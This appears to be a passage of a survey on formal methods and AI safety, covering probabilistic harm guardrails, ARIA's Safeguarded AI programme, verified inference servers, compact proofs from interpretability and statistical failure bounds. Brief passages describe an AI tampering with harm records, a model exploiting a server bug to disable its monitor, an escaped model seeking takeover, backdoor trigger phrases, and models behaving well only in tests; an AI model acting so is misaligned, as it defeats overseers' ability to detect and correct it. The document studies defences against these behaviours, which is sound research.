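The theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior weight above zero. This requirement replaces the assumption that a single model is within δ of reality, but it is also demanding. If the true theory takes 100 yes-or-no choices to describe, and the prior treats all combinations equally, then p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For q = 0.05, α must then be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The system would have to take into account theories that the data had almost completely refuted, and some of them would probably predict disaster from any action. More data helps by reducing the weight of wrong theories, but only if their predictions differ from the true theory's.

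Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Their average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a set limit.

Across 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions but also blocked nearly every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging over all the theories. Risk also adds up across actions. Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was a 10% risk per action, since taking 25 such risks in a row is fatal 93% of the time.

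An AI might learn to prevent harm from being recorded instead of preventing the harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts real harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well, so with a small enough α, the system probably keeps both. If the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system will refuse to tamper, because it follows whichever theory predicts more harm.

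Like the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the method needs a definition of harm. The definition could be in ordinary language, with different theories representing different interpretations of it. Calculating the exact weights is impossible for realistic sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate them, but the bound is then only as reliable as the estimates, and an AI might find actions whose danger the estimator misses. They list this as an open problem, along with how to limit excessive caution. For a DNA synthesiser, a theory that every new sequence is dangerous might go unrefuted for a long time, because the system would never build the sequences that could test it.

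*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) extends this line of work to an AI that only makes predictions. Its guardrail blocks an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so doubling a very small risk raises them by about 0.69, whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds of harm above a limit that people choose. People also have to decide what counts as harm, and the bound doesn't cover harm that would have happened even if the AI had given no answers.

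## How have programmes built on formal methods responded to faster AI progress?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build the guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues had described. It gave its programme, Safeguarded AI, £59 million over four years and put Dalrymple in charge. By mid-2026 ARIA had cancelled the strand meant to develop the AI and was paying teams to verify security software.

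### A gatekeeper for the electricity grid

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out the original plan, which was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper". This would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in one application at a time, such as balancing the electricity grid or designing clinical trials. If an AI proposed how much each power station should generate over the next half hour, the schedule would go ahead only with a proof that no power line overloads in a mathematical model of the grid, or with a low enough bound on the probability of an overload. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/23, so saving even 1% would have been worth more than the programme's whole budget.

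One strand of ARIA's programme would create languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second would develop machine-learning systems that could use these tools, and a third would apply the results. According to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA was to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning strand. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

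### Two reasons for changing course

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI can complete, showed the same trend. Dalrymple now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer then asked why they didn't cancel the strand immediately.

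In *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis from May 2026, the next director, Ammann, gave two reasons for the change. The first was again that AI had advanced faster than expected, which led ARIA to move the £18 million to tooling. The second was that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The original programme was meant to help build that consensus by showing that powerful AI could be useful while operating only through gatekeepers.

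Faster progress explains why ARIA moved the money, but it isn't a reason to give up on gatekeepers, since better models should make them easier to build. The loss of hope for an agreement is a reason, because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems placed behind it, and a single developer who refuses to use one can undo much of the benefit. Secure control software, by contrast, makes a water company better protected against every attacker, including an AI whose developer hasn't joined any agreement. Ammann therefore made society's resilience the new aim.

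ARIA's bet on general-purpose AI models has succeeded for proofs. Anthropic and Theorem used one such model, Claude, to verify open-source libraries. The evidence is weaker for world models, since AI-written descriptions of existing software often don't match the code. A gatekeeper for the grid would need good world models as well as good proofs, and it is less clear that ordinary AI progress will produce those world models.

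### Security first

ARIA's programme now prioritises cybersecurity. It asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate partner tries to break each system. DARPA used the same test, trying to break the system, on its drone and helicopter.

Dalrymple's leading candidate in November 2025 was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now use the internet. A simple specification for the firewall might be

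for every message m, if the firewall forwards m, then m comes from an authorised sender.

Like the biosafety board's signature on a DNA sequence, this requirement concerns data and involves no physics. An engineer at the power company could still send a disastrous instruction, and the firewall would satisfy the requirement by forwarding it.

Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, including energy grids and medical devices. One method in the thesis is a neural certificate. Let x be how far a system is from its target and f(x) how far it is one step later. A certificate is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, with

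V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

If a controller halves the deviation at each step, V(x) = x² works, because V falls to a quarter of its previous value. For a power grid, nobody could write down a suitable V by hand, but engineers could train a neural network to represent one. Checking V is much easier than finding it, but still requires proving the inequality for every state in the region. If V is a network, that is a neural-network verification problem, with the usual limits on size.

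ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory and another on verifying neural networks. Others remain active, such as an Oxford project on certifying AI agents. "Closed" may mean only that a grant has ended, so the list is weak evidence that ARIA has lost interest in theory. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann still considers it an open question how much AI can help if people can't be sure it is aligned and reliable. A checker catches bad proofs, but the same AI may have helped to write the specification they are checked against.

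### MIRI turns to governments

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, had worked on mathematical foundations for far longer. Its researchers produced the work on agents that approve their successors and on logical induction. They had no system to verify and were mostly trying to find concepts clear enough to reason with. For example, the phrase "an AI that trusts its successor" is vague, and the obstacle from Löb's theorem shows what goes wrong in one precise version of it.

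Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, called this aim "deconfusion" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He also described a newer line of research that relied more on engineering, and announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how far the newer research got, but MIRI reported in 2020 that it had gone less well than hoped.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research and began to argue for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

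MIRI turned to an international agreement because it thought the research would be too late, while ARIA turned to security because it thought an agreement would come too late. They also worry about somewhat different dangers. Verified software helps against an AI that attacks through computer networks, but MIRI expects a superintelligent system to have many other options, which a secure firewall would not stop. Both decisions are judgements about timing and are not evidence against the mathematics itself. MIRI's depends on a forecast of extinction that many researchers reject.

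### What experts put on their lists

The Singapore Consensus of 2025 grew out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its suggestions for formal verification include proofs about the software around a general-purpose model. It shows which topics the participants were willing to list together, but it is poor evidence of how strongly they favoured any one of them.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked areas of AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. Formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance and was not among the six most cost-effective areas. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first in importance, rules for what AI agents may access came third,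 and hardware that protects a model's parameters while they are in use came fourth.

With so few participants, the difference between sixth and ninth place may mean little. Some of the authors also have a commercial interest in the results. One co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper discloses that the recommendation on formal verification fits the company's products. Authors from the security company Irregular, which sells red-teaming, helped design the interviews, and standards for red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness. RAND, the American research organisation where some other authors work, had independent reviewers look for such bias.

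The experts ranked formal verification, which Gekker and colleagues describe as mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. An engineer could block such transfers in the software around a model without proving anything about the model's parameters.

Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods specialists on a similar topic in 2026. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the researchers wanted to find out whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Specialists are well placed to judge how hard such work would be, but they are less neutral about whether it should come before other kinds of security, since they have chosen to spend their careers on formal methods. Steratore worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

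### Verifying what the model runs on

Researchers had hoped for more in 2016, when *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* predicted that engineers could build AI on verified foundations such as the seL4 kernel and also verify the designs of the AI systems themselves. Verifying designs seemed most promising for systems made of separate components, where guarantees about the parts combine into a guarantee about the whole, but large language models have no such components.

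*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains why AI progress helps more with proofs about foundational software, such as operating systems and servers, than with proofs about large neural networks. Donaldson worked on formal methods for 12 years, moved to fuzzing because it found real bugs in large programs, and returned when the models of late 2025 became good at proofs. Donaldson writes that formal methods are limited by the labour of writing proofs, the computation that automatic verifiers need, the tools for handling real programming languages, and the shortage of trained people. AI helps greatly with the labour, tools and training, but much less with the computation, because "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". Labour is the main limit on proofs about operating systems and servers, while proofs about large neural networks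 are limited by computation.

With colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, Donaldson has begun an ARIA-funded project called Keystone to verify the software that runs language models for customers. This software has an unusually clear specification. If W stands for the model's parameters and t₁, …, tₙ for the pieces of text so far, the probabilities for the next piece must be

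F(W, t₁, …, tₙ),

where F is the function that the model's layout defines. The formula contains no text from other customers, so a server that always meets it cannot mix one customer's text into another's answer.

Real servers keep intermediate results for the earlier text so they don't have to calculate F from scratch each time. They divide these results into small blocks of memory and record in a table which blocks belong to which request. If one table entry is wrong, a customer's answer may depend on another customer's conversation. Servers also reuse stored results when two requests begin with the same words, and let new requests join a batch while others are still running. Donaldson wants to prove that a server with all these shortcuts still computes F.

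Rounding makes the specification less simple. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 0 if the computer adds first, because the 1 is lost in rounding, and 1 if it subtracts first. Processing several requests together can change the order of the additions, so the specification has to fix an order or allow small errors. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a small error can change which one the model picks.

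F also leaves out response time. A server that reuses stored results answers sooner when somebody has recently sent the same opening words. An attacker could therefore guess a text, send it and measure the delay to learn whether somebody else had sent it, even if every answer were correct. A server that never replied would also give no wrong answers, so protection against overload needs a separate proof.

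A verified server will reproduce a deceptive model's answers exactly, but it can still matter for safety because other protections depend on it. For example, a monitor that reads a model's output is of little use if the model can exploit a bug in the server to switch the monitor off.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and proposes a design for a whole building. The design divides the data centre into separate zones and uses devices that physically allow data to flow only one way. Formally verified protocols control what passes between the zones. RAND thinks such centres could be built now with proven technology, but their fixed software and limited connections would not suit most customers. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

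### Hardening everything else

Protecting possible targets also avoids a difficult specification. In a 2024 online debate with Omohundro, one critic pointed out that engineers could plausibly prove a program secure against attack, but not that it would never harm another program. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database somewhere on the internet, and to rule that out, the proof would need a description of every such database. Engineers who verify the database itself need to describe only that database. By then Omohundro was also concentrating on this kind of protection, to defend infrastructure against attacks by AI.

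*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* argues that the prospect of superintelligence could justify far more protection than would normally be worth the money. A model that escaped its developer might find it harder to take over if the power grid were secure. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes that charities train more specialists and pay to secure products whose makers have little reason to do it themselves, such as software for small banks and hospitals.

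Another participant in the debate objected that an AI could act outside the protected systems, for example by building its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. Hardening also has to cover a very large number of systems, because an attacker needs only one weak system. But hardening is still useful when only some owners take part, much more so than a gatekeeper that only some developers adopt.

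### How the forecasts turned out

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD by 2026. The forecast was correct, and if anything too cautious, since Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem that year. Omohundro also believed that this ability would lead to many safety applications. It has begun to do so for software, with the proofs about open-source libraries and Signal, but not for the physical systems that Omohundro also had in mind.

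A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had argued that building general AI that provably meets human requirements "will soon be technically feasible". They gave no date, so the forecast cannot strictly be proved wrong, but three years later nobody has built such a system or come close. They relied on AI to write proofs and to work out what trained networks compute. AI now writes the proofs, but nobody has turned a large trained network into a program that a proof could cover.

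The programmes' hope for verified hardware looks more realistic than it did. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one formal-methods specialist with consumer AI subscriptions took five weeks to develop a verified system from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified systems of this kind took expert teams years. The author does not claim that others could do the same, and the strength of the proof differs from layer to layer. This is a single case, but it shows that one specialist can now be enough for a small system.

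In the debate with Omohundro, a critic also offered to bet against his claim that known physics completely describes everything in ordinary human experience. The critic offered high odds that at least one everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. The opinion of physicists would decide the bet. The offer had no deadline, and the bet would not have settled the dispute about safety, which depends on whether anyone can do the calculations.

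The Linux kernel is a harder test of the claim that verification takes little work with AI, because it is enormous, changes constantly and was not designed to be verified. The formal-methods company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. are trying to verify a small part of it with RAND funding. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, they are targeting about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which encrypts internet connections, and hope to cut the work from person-years to person-days. At the rate seL4 was verified, 1,200 lines would take nearly three person-years. The whole kernel has about 40 million lines, so even complete success would cover roughly one line in 30,000.

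## Can understanding a network's internals shorten proofs about it?

Insertion sort has a short proof of correctness because people know what its parts do, but they usually don't know what the parts of a trained network do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. A correct explanation should supply the lemmas needed for a shorter proof about the network.

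Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on very small networks. They wanted theorems of the form

the network answers correctly on at least a fraction b of all possible inputs.

Two proofs that a network's accuracy is at least b are always available. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Setting b to 0 takes no computation but gives no information, and researchers call this bound vacuous. A compact proof needs much less computation than checking every input and still gives a useful b. It combines a program that calculates b from the network's parameters with a general argument that b can never exceed the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation the program does.

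### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention step and, judging by its layout, about 8,300 parameters. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to run them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

The attention step gives each of the four numbers a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. The weight depends almost entirely on a number's size, and increasing the number by one multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever it attended to into the output. Given 50, 52, 49, 40, it puts about 90% of the weight on 52, so it outputs 52. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a direct path that carries the last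 number past the attention step.

Each part of this explanation removes some computation from the proof. The output depends on a weighted average, so if the model outputs 52 when 52 appears with each smaller number separately, it also outputs 52 when it appears with a mixture of them. The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. For the example, it checks sequences made of 52, 40 and either 50 or 49. There are at most 64³ such triples, or about 262,000. Because order hardly matters, the proof can also assume the worst order for each triple without weakening the result much.

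A proof that needs less computation considers only pairs of numbers. Small numbers get very little attention, so the proof can assume that each one has the worst effect any sufficiently small number could have. It also calculates the direct path's worst effect once and assumes it everywhere.

Another shortcut simplifies the 64-by-64 table of attention scores. One pattern, a column of 64 numbers multiplied by a row of 64 numbers, accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The proof can use this pattern and bound how much the rest contributes.

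| Proof | Estimated operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check triples | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Check pairs, with the most shortcuts | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

By these estimates, checking triples takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The later shortcuts lower the bound quickly and save no computation on networks this small. They would help only with a larger vocabulary or wider layers.

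Checking triples saves more computation as the list gets longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there are about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, far too many to run, while the computation needed to check triples grows only with the square of the list's length.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are variants of the proof that checks pairs. The accuracy a strategy can guarantee depends heavily on how it combines worst cases. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = −y, g = y + z, y lies between 0 and 10, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, because it uses y = 10 for f and y = 0 for g. The average of g over z is y. Moving this average from g to f turns f into −y + y = 0 and g into z, so the bound becomes −0.1, which is exact. Without this trick, the proof that checks pairs guarantees an accuracy of only 34.9%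 instead of 70.2%.

The bounds also measured how good the explanation was. For proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the model's attention table was closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of this kind for accuracy and simplicity. Interpretability researchers need such tests because an explanation can sound convincing and still be incomplete.

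### Small errors that a proof must add up

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them out takes much of the computation. A proof could use less computation by keeping the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the small remainders. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous.

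The researchers call this problem structureless error. The remainders look like random noise, and in the real network they mostly cancel out. But a proof can rely on this cancellation only if it shows that the cancellation happens, and the only way the researchers knew to show that was to multiply the matrices out after all. Otherwise the proof has to assume that every remainder pushes the output in the same harmful direction.

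The worst-case change can be much larger than the typical one. Suppose 10,000 remainders each change a score by 0.01, up or down. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about 1, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. If all the changes go in the same direction, the total is 100. When the right answer leads by 5, random changes almost certainly won't alter the network's answer, but a proof that must allow for the worst case fails.

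Better interpretability might not solve this, because explaining the structure found in a network does not prove that the remainder has none. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short reason why the noise stays small. This is speculation, but if they are right, even a perfect understanding of such a network would not produce a compact proof. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic arguments, which estimate a typical case.

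### Adding on a circle and combining permutations

The transformers that find the largest number have no layers of ReLU units, which contain most of an ordinary transformer's parameters. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with one such layer of 512 units. The network computes a + b modulo 59, the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so for 40 and 30 it should output 11.

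Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers on circles, as on a clock face, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box. Yip and colleagues worked out that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, as in a school exercise on integration. The network does this for several values of k and adds the results.

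This explanation makes it possible to bound the layer's error without running all 3,481 possible inputs. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so a rectangle's width limits its error, and the proof only has to add up the widths. The proven upper bound on the relative error is 48% to 70%, depending on k, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Part of the difference arises because some rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it. These two errors partly cancel, but the researchers knew no computationally efficient way to prove by how much. The proof covers only the layer's output, not the accuracy of the whole network.

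In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained accuracy bounds for whole networks with a ReLU layer. The networks' task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how networks do this, and Wu and colleagues found a more complete one.

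The researchers used the explanation to build an idealised copy of each network that follows it exactly. The task is so symmetrical that running this copy on one input shows how it behaves on all of them. The proof then bounds how far the real network can differ from the copy. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the copy and the difference can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network also gives the right answer.

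The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, but gave a bound of 0% for about half. They took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network.

Many of the networks with a bound of 0% turned out to work differently from the explanation, so the failed proofs reflected real gaps in the researchers' understanding. Experiments on the networks' parts might have missed these gaps. When Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier team's experiments on a network that could not fit that team's explanation, the results still seemed to support the explanation. However, a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have relied on too many worst-case assumptions.

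### A small language model

People had to write each of these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activity across all its layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something people recognise, such as a character's name. The proof uses these features to predict what each layer will do and puts an upper limit on the prediction's error.

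The errors carry over from layer to layer. If εₗ is the error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ a · εₗ₋₁ + δ,

where a is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the new error it adds. Suppose a = 2 and δ = 0.01. The bound is 0.15 after four layers and about 10 after ten layers.

Much of δ comes from features that feed into the same unit. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the unit outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Treating the features separately gives ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3 instead. Considering every combination of features would avoid the error, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

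The researchers tried the method on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. They obtained a non-vacuous bound for a single ReLU layer, but not for the whole model. They then penalised the crosscoder during training whenever several features contributed to the same unit. This raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63% of the full description's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without the penalty.

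These figures show that training can make an explanation easier to use in a proof. But better bounds alone would not have been enough, because the description was poor in the later layers. It preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance but only 13% of the last layer's.

Proving some properties of a network requires less understanding of its internals than proving its accuracy does. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a given text "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that the output stays the same whatever is added after the text, up to some length. Such a proof covers an enormous number of inputs. The algorithm handled a one-layer transformer with most of the usual components, including layer normalisation. Knowing that a text makes the model ignore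 anything added after it is useful, but it is far from a guarantee that the model behaves well.

The largest whole networks with a useful accuracy bound from this line of work are still single-layer networks trained on one mathematical task, and the most that has been proved about them is that they give the right answer on most inputs. The closest equivalent for a language model is its average error in predicting the next word of a fixed collection of texts. Anyone can measure that error by running the model on the texts once, so a compact proof of it would mainly test the explanation of the model's internals that it relies on.

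### Certifying an explanation

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs the other way round, to check explanations with a verifier. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that produces a given behaviour without the rest. They usually test a circuit by fixing the other parts at constant values and comparing its outputs with the full network's on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead place the network and its circuit side by side, give both the same input, and ask α,β-CROWN to prove that

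for every input x in the region, |circuit(x) − network(x)| ≤ δ.

The region contains all slightly changed versions of some given images. To find a circuit, a program starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

Hadad and colleagues tested this on image classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and pictures from a taxiing aircraft. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by testing samples matched the network throughout the region, depending on the type of image. All of the circuits found with proofs matched it, and they were only slightly larger. Finding a circuit with proofs took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second by testing samples.

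Removing components one at a time doesn't always find the smallest circuit. If two components always cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output, so both seem essential, even though removing both would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove conditions under which their method avoids this problem, and give a slower search that can find the smallest possible circuit.

The certificate shows that the explanation is faithful near the given images, but it doesn't show that the network's answers are right. The verifier can only handle networks up to a limited size, so the method can't yet be used on large language models. But the low scores of the sampled circuits also suggest a problem for compact proofs, because a proof that relies on a circuit matching the network is valid only if the match also holds on inputs that nobody sampled.

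### From a network to a program

Another approach is to extract a program from the network and verify the program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a tool that automates the extraction for recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and store information about earlier items.

To learn binary addition, for example, the network reads two numbers digit by digit, starting from the right. MIPS records the contents of the network's memory on many examples and finds that they form four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which here are the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS then makes a table of how the bits change at each step and searches for the shortest formulas that fit the table. The formulas take the old carry and the two input digits. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1,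 and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. The result is a few lines of Python that add numbers the way children learn to at school.

Michaud and colleagues verified this program in Dafny and proved that it correctly adds any two binary numbers, including ones much longer than those in the tests. They had to do this by hand and did it for only one program. The proof does not cover the original network, whose memory is only approximately in one of four states and might drift on a long input. To benefit from the theorem, people have to run the program instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed doing this for AI in general, and Tegmark helped develop MIPS.

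MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 simple tasks, all chosen because a small network could learn them perfectly. It failed on finding the largest number seen so far, which is close to the task that Gross and colleagues studied. Some failures occurred because noise in the memory blurred the clusters, and others because the network stored information as continuous quantities, which formed no clusters. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the tasks but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Language models write code far better now, but MIPS is still interesting because it extracts its programs from a trained network.

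Extraction also doesn't guarantee a readable program. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, an early version of MIPS produced correct code full of constants such as 198 and 483. A later version that simplified the network first produced code that just stored five numbers and added them. A program extracted from a language model would have to contain much of the information about the world encoded in the model, so even a tidy one would be enormous.

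### Are trained networks orderly enough?

Both approaches would work better if the internals of large networks were cleanly organized. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains why many researchers doubted that they were. Networks represent more features than they have units, so a single unit often contributes to several unrelated computations, and its weights can't be read like lines of a program.

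Work from 2026 suggests that a network's individual units are easier to interpret than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that describing a language model's computations takes no more of its own units than of the features that researchers extract with additional networks. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about 100 units were enough to control the model's behaviour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the units in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) reports that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

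This helps people understand networks, but much of it concerns what units usually do. A worst-case proof also has to cover the unexplained 10% of units and the secondary functions of the rest. If a layer has 10,000 units and nobody can explain 1,000 of them, the proof must assume that all 1,000 push towards the wrong answer together. Knowing that something rarely happens is also not enough for a guarantee about every input. Somebody could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a secret phrase, and the units that respond to the phrase would look inactive on ordinary text.

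Average accuracy is easier to prove, because the proof can count the difficult inputs as errors, provided it can identify them with little computation. Errors still grow with depth. In the example where each layer can double an error, making every layer's new error ten times smaller allows only three more layers before the bound is as bad as before. Tidier units reduce the new error but don't necessarily reduce the doubling.

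Developers can also train networks to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. The circuits became small enough for people to follow, but the models were less capable for their size. The researchers also could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

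Such models would be a good test for compact proofs, because sparse connections directly address the problem of structureless error. When a unit adds up 10,000 small errors, the worst-case total error is about 100 times the typical one, but with only ten errors it is about three times the typical one. A proof can often still work with a gap that small.

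## What can be bounded without a proof?

Nobody has a compact proof about a large language model, but testers can bound how often one fails without knowing anything about its internals. They run it many times and count the failures, as with the sorting function that passed 3,000 random tests. The chance of n passes in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−pn) when the failure rate p is small, and it falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

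3/n.

If a model shows no failures in n independent random trials, then its failure rate on the distribution sampled is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 7/n with 99.9% confidence. The bound does not depend on the model's size. Randomised smoothing also relies on counting outcomes over random samples.

### Three billion clean trials

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in a billion prompts. By the 3/n rule, this takes three billion runs without a failure. At one second per run, that is 95 years on one machine or five weeks on 1,000 machines. A single failure among the three billion raises the bound to about 1.6 in a billion. The developer also needs a reliable way to recognise dangerous answers. If the detection method misses half of them, three billion runs with no detected failure show only that the rate is below two in a billion.

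The bound also no longer applies when the inputs change. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in the tests, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most k, but k can be enormous. For example, a phrase that always makes the model misbehave might appear in one test prompt in ten billion, so three billion tests would probably miss it. If users then share the phrase online until it appears in one prompt in a thousand, the same model's failure rate becomes ten million times higher.

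A model that can tell a test from real use is harder still, because it could behave well in any number of such tests and badly afterwards. AIcrowd, which hosts machine-learning contests, notes that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", situations staged to tempt it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give every input the model might meet in use at least a tiny probability. A model that misbehaves only in real use would then have a failure rate above zero, but perhaps far too small to find by sampling. Developers would need another way to estimate it, and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that random text could not meet it by accident.

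### Bounds from compression

Developers can also measure a model's error on its training data. This error is usually lower than the error on new examples, because training adjusted the parameters to fit the training data. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on how much higher the error can be on new examples from the same source.

The simplest bound of this kind works by counting models. For one model chosen in advance, the chance that its error on N independent examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2Nt²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for every model that training could have chosen. If each has a description of C bits, there are at most 2^C of them, and the chance that at least one is misleading is at most 2^C · e^(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

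true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N),

where errors lie between 0 and 1. Take a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on a billion examples. The square root is about 2.4, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. If the same model fitted into eight million bits, the square root would be only 0.05.

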